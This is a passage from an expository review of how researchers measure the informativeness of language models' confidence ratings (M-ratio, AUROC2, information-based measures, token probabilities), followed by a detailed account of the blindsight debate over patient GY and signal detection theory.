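*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) uses tasks that meet this requirement. Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In one task, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, and in another, whether it came from speech or writing. For the third, they deleted a "the" from about half of the sentences, and the models judged whether a "the" was missing. In each task's prompt, they also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

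Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the sentiment task and 10,000 in each of the other tasks. The sentiment task needed more trials because the models made few errors on it. Their d′ was about 3.2, and they misjudged roughly 5 percent of the sentences, which gave about 1,000 errors per model to analyze.

| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
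| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are well above 0, so the ratings were informative, but they are below 1, so an ideal observer's ratings would have been more informative. GPT-5's M-ratio barely changed between tasks, but Mistral's fell from 0.90 to 0.69, so a result from one task may not hold for another. GPT-5 reasoned in text before answering, while DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off, which may explain some of the difference between them.

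AUROC2, by contrast, had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′ across the nine cases, as expected from a measure that rises when a task gets easier. GPT-5's AUROC2 dropped from 0.87 on sentiment to 0.73 on speech and writing, although its M-ratio was the same on both. The two measures can also rank a pair of cases in opposite orders. DeepSeek judging sentiment has a higher AUROC2 than Mistral judging speech and writing (0.80 against 0.67), but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). DeepSeek's ratings would be more useful for finding the errors in a batch of answers. Mistral's ratings preserved a larger share of the evidence behind its answers, but it had less evidence to begin with.

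Differences in d′ probably explain only part of the variation in AUROC2. Ties between ratings also seem to have lowered it in the tasks where the models used fewer ratings. The models used the full rating scale only in the sentiment task, and Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings in the other tasks. Mistral's meta-d′ for the missing "the" was 0.86. By the ideal-observer formulas, an observer with that meta-d′ and a fine rating scale would have an AUROC2 of about 0.64, but Mistral's was 0.55. For GPT-5 on sentiment, the same calculation gives 0.88, almost exactly the observed value.

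Servajean and Servajean do not claim that the models monitor themselves. They want to know whether the ratings predict errors, whatever process produces them.

### Why M-ratio fails on open-ended questions

An open-ended question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" doesn't give the model two stimuli to tell apart or two responses to choose between. It therefore has no d′ in the ordinary sense, which leaves M-ratio without a denominator. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains what happens if researchers calculate M-ratio anyway.

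Some studies of language models have to compute d′ by treating correct answers and errors as the two stimuli and confidence as the response. The resulting d′ measures how well confidence separates correct answers from errors, which is what meta-d′ is supposed to measure. Because both numbers come from the same table of counts, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ (M-ratio) is close to 1 however good or bad the confidence is. An earlier version of Cacioli's study computed M-ratio this way. The small differences between models turned out to reflect whether the evidence varied more among correct answers or among errors (rank correlation 0.95), so Cacioli dropped the measure.

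The data come from four small models whose parameters anyone can download. Each answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperature settings, giving 224,000 trials in total. Cacioli used the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer as the measure of confidence, instead of asking the models to rate their confidence. The results therefore show how much information about correctness these probabilities contain, not how well the models report that information.

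In place of M-ratio, Cacioli used a measure from information theory:

meta-I₂ᵣ = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before one knows the confidence, and I(correct; confidence) is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. Rater A in the earlier example got 150 of 200 answers right, so the uncertainty about any one answer is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether A reported high or low confidence reduces this to 0.73 bits. The ratings therefore remove about 10 percent of the uncertainty, and the measure is 0.10. Estimates from limited data tend to be too high, so Cacioli shuffled the confidence values 2,000 times and subtracted the score that the shuffled data produced.

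This measure doesn't require two stimuli or assume bell curves, but it doesn't fully replace M-ratio. An easier task can still raise it, because it divides by the total uncertainty about correctness rather than by what an ideal observer could have known. In Cacioli's data, it also ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC2.

The original headline finding was that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Cacioli later discovered that this came mostly from a scoring error. A program had marked an answer correct only if it matched an accepted answer exactly or nearly so, and it often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. A comparison with 1,200 human judgments showed that it had missed 53 percent of one model's correct answers and 26 percent of another's. Cacioli changed the program to accept any answer that contained an accepted one:

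| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | meta-I₂ᵣ before | meta-I₂ᵣ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Base | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

These figures are for TriviaQA, the larger of the two question sets. The rank correlation between accuracy and meta-I₂ᵣ was −1.00 before the correction and −0.80 afterwards, which means little with four models. On the other question set it was 0. Mistral's apparent advantage disappeared after the correction. A further human check found that about 18 percent of the answers still marked wrong were correct. Every type 2 measure depends on knowing which answers are wrong, and mislabeled answers can bias the result for or against a model.

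The practical finding still held after the correction. If Llama-3-8B Base gave only the half of its answers with the highest token probabilities, its accuracy would rise from 48 to 74 percent. Gemma-2's probabilities were the least informative, and its accuracy would rise the least, from 63 to 80 percent.

### Round numbers and the rating scale

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) used M-ratio to compare rating scales for the confidence that models state in words. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects; GSM8K, a set of math word problems; and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

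No model used more than 28 of the 101 available values, and each model's three most common values made up 78 to 92 percent of its ratings. Gemini gave a rating of 100 on 68 percent of the questions, but only 79 percent of those answers were right. Round numbers remained common when Dai and Wang changed the scale to run from 3 to 38. At least 58 percent of every model's ratings were multiples of five, and 21 percent of one model's ratings were clearly outside the permitted range.

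Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. They included a seventh model in this comparison, and every model had a higher M-ratio on the 0 to 20 scale than on the 0 to 100 scale. The average rose from 0.76 to 0.82. But their formulas for the two parts of the ratio are:

d′ = z(H₁) − z(F₁)

meta-d′ = z(H₂) − z(F₂)

In both lines, H is the proportion of correct answers with confidence above a threshold, and F is the same proportion for errors, so only the threshold can differ. Cacioli's objection therefore applies in full, because neither line measures how well the model can tell two stimuli apart, and the tests don't have two stimuli. With the same threshold in both lines, the ratio would be exactly 1. By these formulas, any other value comes from dividing the confidence scale at two different points. The quantity Dai and Wang call meta-d′ is the type 2 d′ that changes when an observer becomes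 more cautious.

Changing the scale can also shift these thresholds. In one version of the analysis, Dai and Wang counted ratings above 90 percent of the range as high confidence, which means 91 to 100 on the longer scale but 19 and 20 on the shorter one. If a model often answers 90 or 95, its ratings may fall on different sides of the threshold on the two scales, even if it identifies its errors equally well on both.

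The M-ratio results therefore don't show that the 0 to 20 scale is better, that scales such as 60 to 100 make metacognition worse, or that models with more tightly clustered ratings are less efficient. Several other results don't depend on M-ratio, including the clustering, the out-of-range ratings and the finding that the scale had almost no effect on accuracy.

Dai and Wang also report better calibration on the shorter scale, as measured by a lower expected calibration error (ECE). ECE groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with equal-width bins, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that held equal numbers of answers. Most of the improvement came from how the clustered ratings fell into the equal-width bins.

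AUROC2 would be a better test of the two scales, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0 to 100 scale, and some of those values are impossible given their other figures. Their figures for accuracy and frequency imply that Gemini gave the maximum rating of 100 to about 60 percent of its wrong answers. A correct answer can at best tie with one of these, so Gemini's AUROC2 could be at most about 0.62, even if its other ratings separated right from wrong answers perfectly. Dai and Wang report 0.79, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong.

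Other studies also found clustering. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, excluded one set of numerical ratings because Gemma 4 31B gave a rating of 100 more than 98 percent of the time. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which used medical examination questions and case descriptions, two GPT-6 models often gave probabilities exactly on the boundaries between calibration bins, which suggests that clustering continues in newer models.

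### Frontier models in 2026

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), the broadest recent comparison of stated confidence, uses AUROC2. It tested 33 models in March and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. For each question, the model gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100.

AUROC2 ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B, whose ratings carried no information about its errors, to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.65, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.77. On average, the ratings were most informative in applied and professional subjects (0.75) and least informative in formal reasoning and natural science (0.66 each).

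Here too, a finding came from a processing error. When Cacioli's program couldn't extract a confidence rating from a reply, it filled in 50, which happened for 980 of the 1,500 replies from GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The first version of the atlas gave that model an AUROC2 of 0.53 and described its self-monitoring as anomalous. When only the replies with real ratings are counted, its AUROC2 is 0.80.

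AUROC2 can improve between model generations either because the newer model gives its wrong answers lower confidence ratings or because it no longer makes the confident errors that lowered the older model's score. To separate these explanations, Cacioli looked at questions that the older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70.

AUROC2 rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model gave more correct answers. Gemma 4 answered 83 percent of those questions correctly, but its confidence was hardly lower on the ones it still got wrong. Its average confidence was 91 on the 32 questions that only it got wrong.

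From Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, AUROC2 rose from 0.71 to 0.80. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35 percent of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but confidence on the rest fell from 89 to 81. Cacioli interprets this as better monitoring. Selecting questions for high confidence and measuring again should produce some decline, but Opus 4.7 showed no further decline when Cacioli compared it with Opus 4.5 in the same way, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

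### Stated confidence and token probabilities

A model computes token probabilities to generate text and doesn't state them, so they aren't self-reports, but they are a useful comparison for its stated confidence. If the probabilities separate the model's correct answers from its errors better than its stated confidence does, the model has information about its reliability that it isn't reporting.

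*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) found that token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, according to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026). Kadavath and colleagues also showed models a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and took the probability of "True" as the model's confidence. This method is halfway between the two kinds of measure, since the experimenter asks the model whether the answer is correct but reads the probability directly.

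Later comparisons gave conflicting results on whether stated confidence or token probability was better. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) found one reason. The probability of an answer's tokens depends on the text before them, so it reflects how natural the wording is there as well as how likely the answer is to be right. They had five open-weight models answer questions from four datasets and state a probability that each answer was correct. They then measured the token probabilities of the same answers in different contexts.

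Token probabilities had an average AUROC2 of 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt clearly reversed which measure was better. Even two prompts that don't mention confidence could lead to different conclusions. Anyone claiming that a model's statements are worse than its token probabilities therefore needs to specify which prompt was used to measure those probabilities.

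Kumaran's 2026 study avoided much of this problem by using multiple-choice questions and reading the probabilities of the option letters when the model chose its answer. In four models that answered without writing out their reasoning, these probabilities had AUROC2 values of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68 for the models' confidence ratings from 0 to 100. The letter probabilities contained information about correctness that the ratings lacked.

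Token probability lost its advantage over stated confidence in models that reason in text before answering, with stated confidence better in four of seven comparisons. When such a model writes its final answer, the earlier text has often determined what it will be, so the last token's probability captures only part of the uncertainty. The model can also reread its reasoning when it rates its confidence, so an accurate rating is weaker evidence that it has access to an internal state.

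Kumaran also tested whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. After a model answered a question and rated its confidence, Kumaran showed it the answer again and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and replacing it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

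This gap could arise simply because a model withholds an answer whenever its estimate of correctness is low. The estimate would then predict the choice better than it predicts the truth. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). The link to the later choice also remained after controlling for question difficulty. Part of a confidence rating seems to reflect how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

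A confidence rating could depend on a real internal state and still score poorly on every type 2 measure, because these measures compare ratings with whether the model's answers are correct. If the state is a readiness to commit to an answer, the rating may be grounded in that state but wrongly labeled as a probability of being right.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found more direct evidence of grounding. They changed Gemma 3 27B's activations at the line break right after its answer. Pushing them toward the pattern typical of high-confidence trials raised the model's confidence rating, and pushing them the other way lowered it. In another experiment, they replaced the activations at that position in a high-confidence trial with those from a low-confidence trial. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same.

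They also found that the activations at this position explained variation in the ratings that token probabilities did not, which they interpreted as a richer evaluation of answer quality. Kumaran's later results make that interpretation less certain, because the part of the rating that token probabilities did not explain was almost unrelated to correctness.

### Ratings that follow the difficulty of the question

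A model's confidence ratings can be informative even if it doesn't monitor its own answers. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about popular films and 50 of 100 about obscure chemistry. It rates its confidence at 90 for every film answer and 50 for every chemistry answer. Its calibration is perfect, and its AUROC2 is 0.74, higher than GPT-5.4's score in the atlas. But within either subject, the ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model could produce them using only the difficulty of each subject.

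A model could get a high M-ratio without using any information about how it reached its answers. In Servajean and Servajean's sentiment task, some sentences are obviously positive or negative and others are ambiguous, so a model could produce good confidence ratings by judging how clear each sentence is.

Some of the atlas results fit this pattern. On the 80 questions that Opus 4.1 had confidently answered wrong, Opus 4.5's confidence averaged 81 when it was also wrong and 78 when it was right. Its ratings seem to have reflected the difficulty of these questions, but they were no higher on the ones it solved. The sample is small, and Cacioli chose it from Opus 4.1's errors, so it doesn't show how Opus 4.5 performs on questions in general.

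Kim and Kang tested more directly whether confidence depends on the answer by varying the answer to the same question. The model saw either the reference answer or another model's wrong answer, and wrote only the probability that the answer was correct. If this probability reflects the answer's quality, it should be much higher for the reference answer, but the models barely distinguished the two. The models also tended to favor their own wrong answers. Kim and Kang cite Seo and colleagues, who likewise found that stated confidence can be largely independent of the answer.

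The models' confidence ratings depended at least partly on the answer. When Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues replaced the activations for the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest category. However, detecting that an answer has become meaningless is much easier than detecting that a plausible answer is wrong.

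## Blindsight and the dispute over what its reports show

Some language models have information about their own accuracy that they don't report. The best-known human parallel is blindsight, which occurs in some people with damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), the area through which most visual information reaches the rest of the cortex. These people say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can correctly guess what is there.

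If blindsight patients are right when they deny seeing anything, people can use visual information without any experience of it. But the patients may see very poorly and be unwilling to call it seeing. An experimenter whose language model denies noticing anything unusual has to choose between similar explanations.

### DB and GY

Lawrence Weiskrantz, who introduced the term "blindsight", first studied DB, a man with a lesion in his right V1 who reported seeing nothing in the left half of his visual field. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes the early experiments, in which Weiskrantz and colleagues flashed a light in the blind area and had DB guess where it was. His eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but he was clearly accurate when he reached for it with a finger, especially when it was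 large. He also did well above chance at telling an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one. Decades later, Trevethan and colleagues (2007) found that DB's detection stayed above chance even with patterns so small, faint and still that the experimenters had trouble seeing them.

DB is no longer a clear example, because metal clips in his brain prevent a proper scan of the lesion and he seems to have recovered some sight. Most of the debate is about GY. When he was eight, a traffic accident led to the loss of all of V1 in his left hemisphere except a small part that serves the center of vision. "I've lost all the vision to my right," he says in an interview that the philosopher Ian Phillips quotes in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021).

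In 1997, Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz flashed a black disc in GY's blind field during one of two short intervals and asked him which interval contained it. When he knew where the disc would appear, he was right on 98 percent of trials at one location and 97 percent at another. He reported awareness of the disc on 65 and 62 percent of these trials. Even if all his errors came on the trials where he reported no awareness, he would still have been right on 94 and 92 percent of them.

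Weiskrantz distinguished two types of blindsight. In type I, the patient discriminates stimuli successfully but reports no awareness. In type II, the patient reports some awareness, often a "feeling" that something happened, but doesn't call it seeing. The same patient can show both, depending on the stimulus.

### Saying no and choosing correctly

Weiskrantz defended the orthodox reading, that type I blindsight is discrimination without awareness. If so, good performance doesn't show that a person is conscious of what they are responding to. Phillips thinks that blindsight is conscious vision, severely degraded and different in quality from ordinary sight, and that patients don't acknowledge it because their criterion for reporting that they see something is very conservative. Campion, Latto and Smith made a similar argument in 1983.

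Signal detection theory shows how a single weak signal could produce both the denials and the correct choices. The criterion affects only the yes/no answers. In a two-interval task like Kentridge's, the observer just picks the interval with the stronger evidence. In one yes/no experiment, GY had a criterion (c) of 1.867, almost two standard deviations above the neutral point. The table shows what the theory predicts for observers with this criterion and different levels of sensitivity:

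| d′ | Says yes when a stimulus is present | Says yes when nothing is there | Picks the correct interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.9% | 76% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.2% | 92% |
| 3 | 36% | 0.04% | 98% |

The last column is N(d′/√2), because the difference between two noisy samples has √2 times the standard deviation of either sample. The observer with a d′ of 1 denies seeing 91 percent of the stimuli but still picks the correct interval three times out of four. Fitting GY's 1997 results in the same way gives a d′ of about 2.9 for his score of 98 percent. If his reports of awareness were ordinary yes responses to the disc, a rate of 65 percent would imply a criterion of about 1.1, which is conservative but less so than 1.867.

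The same reasoning applies when the patient must say what the stimulus was. Suppose an observer says a line is present only if the evidence for it reaches 2.4. On one trial, the evidence is 1.4 for a horizontal line and 0.3 for a vertical line. The observer says "nothing there", but picks "horizontal" if forced to choose.

Healthy people can produce this pattern too. Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris (2013), in *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, used a magnetic pulse to the back of the head to disrupt vision in ten volunteers, including themselves. The volunteers said whether they had seen a tilted bar and then chose its direction. As in earlier studies of this kind, their responses looked like blindsight. But Lloyd and colleagues found no real difference in sensitivity (d′) between the two tasks, and two further experiments gave the same result. Correct guesses after a "no" therefore aren't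 enough to show unconscious vision.

Phillips's reading also predicts that patients will report awareness if something relaxes their criterion. Stoerig and Barth showed GY a bright light at many positions in his blind field. He almost never pressed a button when told to press it if he saw something, but he responded across large parts of the same area when told to press it if he was "aware of" something. Patients also report more awareness on graded scales than when they can answer only yes or no.

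In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, a reply to Phillips, Michel and Lau accept that blindsight patients are aware of some stimuli but doubt that this awareness explains the patients' choices. A patient might sense that something appeared, perhaps from their own eye movements, without experiencing the feature they correctly report. Patient SL, whose graded ratings Phillips cites to support his view, reported awareness on more than half of the trials in tasks where she performed at chance.

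Color experiments with GY weaken this objection. GY could tell red from blue 92 percent of the time, but Alexander and Cowey found that his accuracy fell to 48 percent when he kept his eyes closed until the color had appeared. He seems to have relied on how strongly the color's sudden appearance stood out, not on the color itself. He said that red gave him a stronger feeling than green. A vague experience without any color could therefore be enough for him to tell two colors apart, if it was stronger for one than for the other.

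### Comparing yes/no and forced-choice sensitivity

If GY differs from other people only in his criterion, his underlying sensitivity should be the same in both kinds of task once the analysis removes bias. Azzopardi and Cowey (1997), in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?*, tested this with the same stimulus in a yes/no task and a forced-choice task. An observer gets two samples of evidence in the forced-choice task, so measured sensitivity (d′) should in theory be √2 times its yes/no value. Healthy observers' results matched this ratio, but GY's forced-choice sensitivity was significantly higher than his yes/no sensitivity predicted, so bias alone could not explain his results.

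A second study, *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998), limited this conclusion to static stimuli. For moving stimuli, which GY most often reports being aware of, his sensitivity in the two tasks matched, and a difference in criterion could explain why he chose correctly but said no. The criterion of 1.867 also comes from this study. GY's bias almost disappeared when he could say yes if he saw the stimulus and otherwise guess whether one was there.

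The √2 rule may not hold in general. Phillips cites a review by Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney that found little reason to think it does. Michel and Lau respond that the rule's failures may come from calculating d′ as if the evidence varied equally with and without a stimulus. Azzopardi and Cowey avoided that assumption by measuring whole ROC curves, and the rule held for GY's normal field and for motion in his blind field. A general failure of the rule wouldn't explain why it failed only for static stimuli in the blind field.

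These results come from one man, but Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found something similar in two macaques. They trained the monkeys to respond with eye movements in both kinds of task, then removed V1 from the left hemisphere. In the forced-choice task, a target always appeared in one of two places and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes/no task, some trials had no target, and on those the monkey had to keep looking at the center of the screen. As a control, Yoshida and Isa put faint targets in the normal field.

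A monkey that is right on 90 percent of forced-choice trials has presumably located the target on 80 percent and guessed correctly on half of the rest. It should therefore find about 80 percent of the targets in the yes/no task. The table compares this prediction with the results:

| Target | Monkey | Forced choice, correct | Yes/no, predicted | Yes/no, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind field | T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
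| Blind field | A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Faint, normal field | T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Faint, normal field | A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

Reluctance to respond could also lower the yes/no scores. Yoshida and Isa therefore varied how often targets appeared, which shifted the monkeys' criteria, and calculated sensitivity from the resulting ROC curves. In the blind field, sensitivity was still significantly lower in the yes/no task for both monkeys. With faint targets in the normal field, neither monkey showed a significant difference.

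The monkeys were biased toward "yes" in the blind field, the opposite of GY's bias, so a conservative criterion can't have caused the gap. But a monkey's "no" reflects where it expects to get juice, so it is weaker evidence about experience than GY's "no". The experiment shows that V1 damage can make a stimulus harder to detect than to locate, but not what the monkeys experienced.

### An unstable criterion

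A single signal could still explain these results if the criterion moves from trial to trial. An experimenter calculates d′ as if the criterion were fixed, so any movement in it looks like extra noise in the evidence. If the criterion has a standard deviation of s, the yes/no task gives:

apparent d′ = d′ / √(1 + s²)

If the true d′ is 2 and s is 1, the apparent d′ is 1.41. Forced-choice performance stays the same, because the observer only compares the two intervals. Azzopardi and Cowey proposed this explanation themselves in 2001. They found that GY's answers to some stimuli depended on his previous answers in a way that suggests an unstable criterion.

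Phillips and his critics disagree about what makes the criterion unstable. Phillips suggests that people use past experience with similar stimuli to keep a criterion steady. GY relies on his good field in everyday life, so he has little such experience in his blind field. Michel and Lau object that the same should then be true of moving stimuli, yet his two sensitivities agree for those. Phillips could answer that GY's motion vision is better preserved and that he uses it more. Michel and Lau call this answer plausible but speculative, since there is no evidence that patients use their blind field in everyday life.

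Michel and Lau's own explanation is that experience normally keeps the criterion stable, because people naturally say yes when they see something. On this account, GY has no experience of a static stimulus in his blind field, so he has to invent a standard for saying yes and keeps adjusting it. This predicts the difference between static and moving stimuli more directly, but it assumes that GY doesn't experience the static ones, so the instability can't be independent evidence that he doesn't.

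### Two kinds of criterion

Michel and Lau also question whether a criterion effect would make blindsight less real. They distinguish the response criterion, which determines what a person says, from a perceptual criterion, which determines whether visual activity leads to an experience at all. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is there, but this doesn't give people faint experiences of elephants. In blindsight, V1 damage may weaken visual signals while the perceptual criterion stays the same. Useful visual activity would then rarely become conscious, and patients would be correct when they say they saw nothing.

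The formula for c can't distinguish the two kinds of criterion because it uses only the rates of yes responses. Michel and Lau cite effects on c that seem perceptual. In one illusion, extra beeps make people see extra flashes, which is measured as a change in criterion. Researchers have also shifted the criterion in mice by stimulating or suppressing V1 neurons unpredictably from one presentation to the next, too fast for the animals to adopt a new response policy.

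Lau and others had drawn this distinction before, and Phillips responded to it in his original paper. He doubts that a perceptual criterion belongs in signal detection theory, and prefers a theory with one criterion if it explains the same data. He also argues that changes in instructions, response options or motivation are more likely to affect what patients are willing to say than what they see. This explains GY's answers to "see" and "aware" well, but it is less convincing for static stimuli, where sensitivity also differs between yes/no and forced-choice tasks.

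### Equal performance, unequal awareness

Lau argues that researchers should compare awareness only between conditions in which people perform equally well. Suppose researchers compare brain activity on trials when people saw a faint stimulus with activity on trials when they missed it. If people also performed better when they saw it, the difference in activity may reflect stronger visual signals at every stage of processing, from the retina onward. People may have blinked on some of the missed trials, for example. Matching performance is meant to leave only the difference in awareness.

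In 2011, Persaud, Lau and colleagues matched GY's performance in his normal and blind fields by showing weaker stimuli in the normal field. He reported awareness on 43 percent of trials in the normal field and 3 percent in the blind field. If he could also detect the stimuli equally well in both fields, then under signal detection theory his criterion would have to be about 1.7 standard deviations higher in the blind field to explain the difference in his reports.

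Phillips replies that equal scores don't imply equal vision. A color-blind person and someone who can't recognize shapes can both tell that a traffic light means stop, one from its position and the other from its color. He explains a result in healthy people the same way. Lau and Passingham showed people a target, followed by a masking shape after either 33 or 104 milliseconds. People identified the target equally well at both delays but reported seeing it less often at the shorter one. Phillips argues that the two shapes fuse into one at the shorter delay, so people can work out what the target was without seeing it as a separate object.

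GY's blind field seems to lack colors, shapes and objects, which would give him a reason to use a stricter standard for saying he sees something there. After confidently detecting a flickering pattern, he explained, "I imagined flicker, but I didn't actually see flicker." He has also thought of himself as blind on that side since childhood, and much of his importance to science depends on the orthodox reading.

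Michel and Lau think influences such as tiredness or general caution should have reduced GY's bets as well as his reports of awareness. But in the 2011 experiment, he bet on his answers as readily in the blind field as in the normal one, though his bets tracked his accuracy less well in the blind field. His reports also change when researchers alter the contrast, speed or location of a stimulus within the blind field, without a matching change in performance. Michel and Lau consider it ad hoc to say that his experience becomes less visual each time, unless Phillips can identify some other difference in what GY can do.

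If awareness partly consists in having a strong visual signal, matching performance by matching signals removes some of what the researcher wants to study, just as comparing only basketball players with equally long bones would hide some of the effect of height. Defenders of matching answer that awareness and signal strength can vary independently, as they do in blindsight. But this answer assumes the orthodox reading of blindsight, so it can't be used to defend that reading against Phillips.

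It is also unclear how typical GY is. Phillips cites three patients studied by ffytche and Zeki, none of whom showed type I blindsight. Two of them had completely lost the relevant parts of V1 but almost always reported seeing the stimuli, with estimated criteria of only 0.3 and 0.4. Michel and Lau accept that cases like GY's are rare and say this is why they are worth studying. Their argument requires only that discrimination without awareness sometimes happens, so one good example would be enough, though it would not show that V1 damage usually has this effect.

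### Healthy observers

Lau is more skeptical about unconscious perception in people with normal vision. In an informal survey for *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* (Peters and Lau, 2015), 94 percent of respondents believed in subliminal perception, but 64 percent thought nobody had convincingly demonstrated discrimination below the threshold of awareness.

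Peters and Lau used forced choice for awareness as well as discrimination, so that neither measure depended on a criterion for saying yes. On each trial, nine observers viewed two intervals and judged for each whether a grating tilted left or right. Only one interval contained a grating, shown briefly. The other contained only the masking patterns, so any answer about it was a guess. The observers also chose which of their two answers they were more confident in. If they could discriminate the grating without awareness, they would judge its tilt better than chance but be no more likely to choose that answer than the guess.

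Peters and Lau found no sign of this. As soon as observers could judge the tilt above chance, they also bet on the correct interval above chance. When they were right about the tilt 75 percent of the time, they bet on the interval with the grating about 69 percent of the time. An ideal observer showed a similar gap, because judging the tilt requires evidence from one interval, while betting requires comparing two, which adds noise. The gap therefore need not mean that awareness lagged behind performance. The results were similar when observers instead chose the interval in which the grating was more visible.

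The experiment measures awareness by whether observers can tell an informed answer from a guess, so Peters and Lau count a reliable hunch as awareness even if it doesn't feel visual. Their result makes GY's case more unusual, but it doesn't show that he sees anything. With only nine observers and one kind of stimulus, it also can't rule out unconscious perception in healthy people generally.

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when the evidence is this limited. Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues that researchers should assume all perception is conscious until something requires a different explanation. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* argues that many procedures are too conservative in classifying perception as unconscious and may miss real cases. Too strict a criterion for reporting awareness makes unconscious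 perception look more common than it is, but a test that counts every trace of sensitivity as awareness can make unconscious perception impossible to find.

### Accurate feelings without discrimination

Garric and colleagues reported the reverse pattern in 2019 and called it blindsense. In half of the patients they tested, awareness ratings differed between trials with a stimulus in the blind field and trials without one, even though the patients performed at chance in forced-choice tasks. The patients said they felt the stimulus but didn't see it. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) suggests that earlier studies missed this because they didn't let patients report a nonvisual feeling.

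Blindsense is puzzling in signal detection terms. If an observer uses the same evidence in both tasks, the area under the ROC curve for their yes/no ratings should equal their proportion correct in a two-alternative detection task. Someone whose ratings give an area of 0.65 should therefore pick the interval with the stimulus 65 percent of the time. Chance performance in discrimination alone would be less surprising, since one can notice an event without identifying it, but Derrien and colleagues define blindsense as chance performance in both discrimination and detection.

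Some information may shape the patients' ratings in one task but go unused in the other. This would resemble the students whose answers were at chance but whose confidence still tracked their accuracy. A less interesting possibility is that the tasks differed in difficulty or had too few trials to reveal weak detection. Phillips disputes the original interpretation in *Making sense of blindsense*, and Derrien and colleagues agree that the phenomenon is still debated and needs more experiments.

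### What performance can't settle about experience

Experiments on blindsight need to measure choices and reports with the same stimuli, preferably in the same session. An earlier monkey study by Cowey and Stoerig used different displays for its two tasks and ran them months apart, so the animals might have changed strategy. Testing faint stimuli in normal vision shows whether a difference between choices and reports is specific to the damage. The wording of the question also matters, because the same patient can answer "Did you see it?" and "Were you aware of anything?" differently about the same light.

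Replacing the question with a purely behavioral test doesn't remove the subject's criterion, which is how sure he must be that he saw something before he acts on it. Persaud and Cowey told GY, a blindsight patient, to choose the place where a pattern had not appeared. At high contrast in his blind field, he wrongly chose the pattern's actual location 62 percent of the time, almost as often as when he was supposed to choose it (64 percent). Persaud and Cowey concluded that he was using unconscious information that he couldn't control. Phillips points out that GY may have chosen the stronger signal as usual and switched to the other place only when he was sure he had seen the pattern. If his criterion was very conservative, he would almost never have switched.

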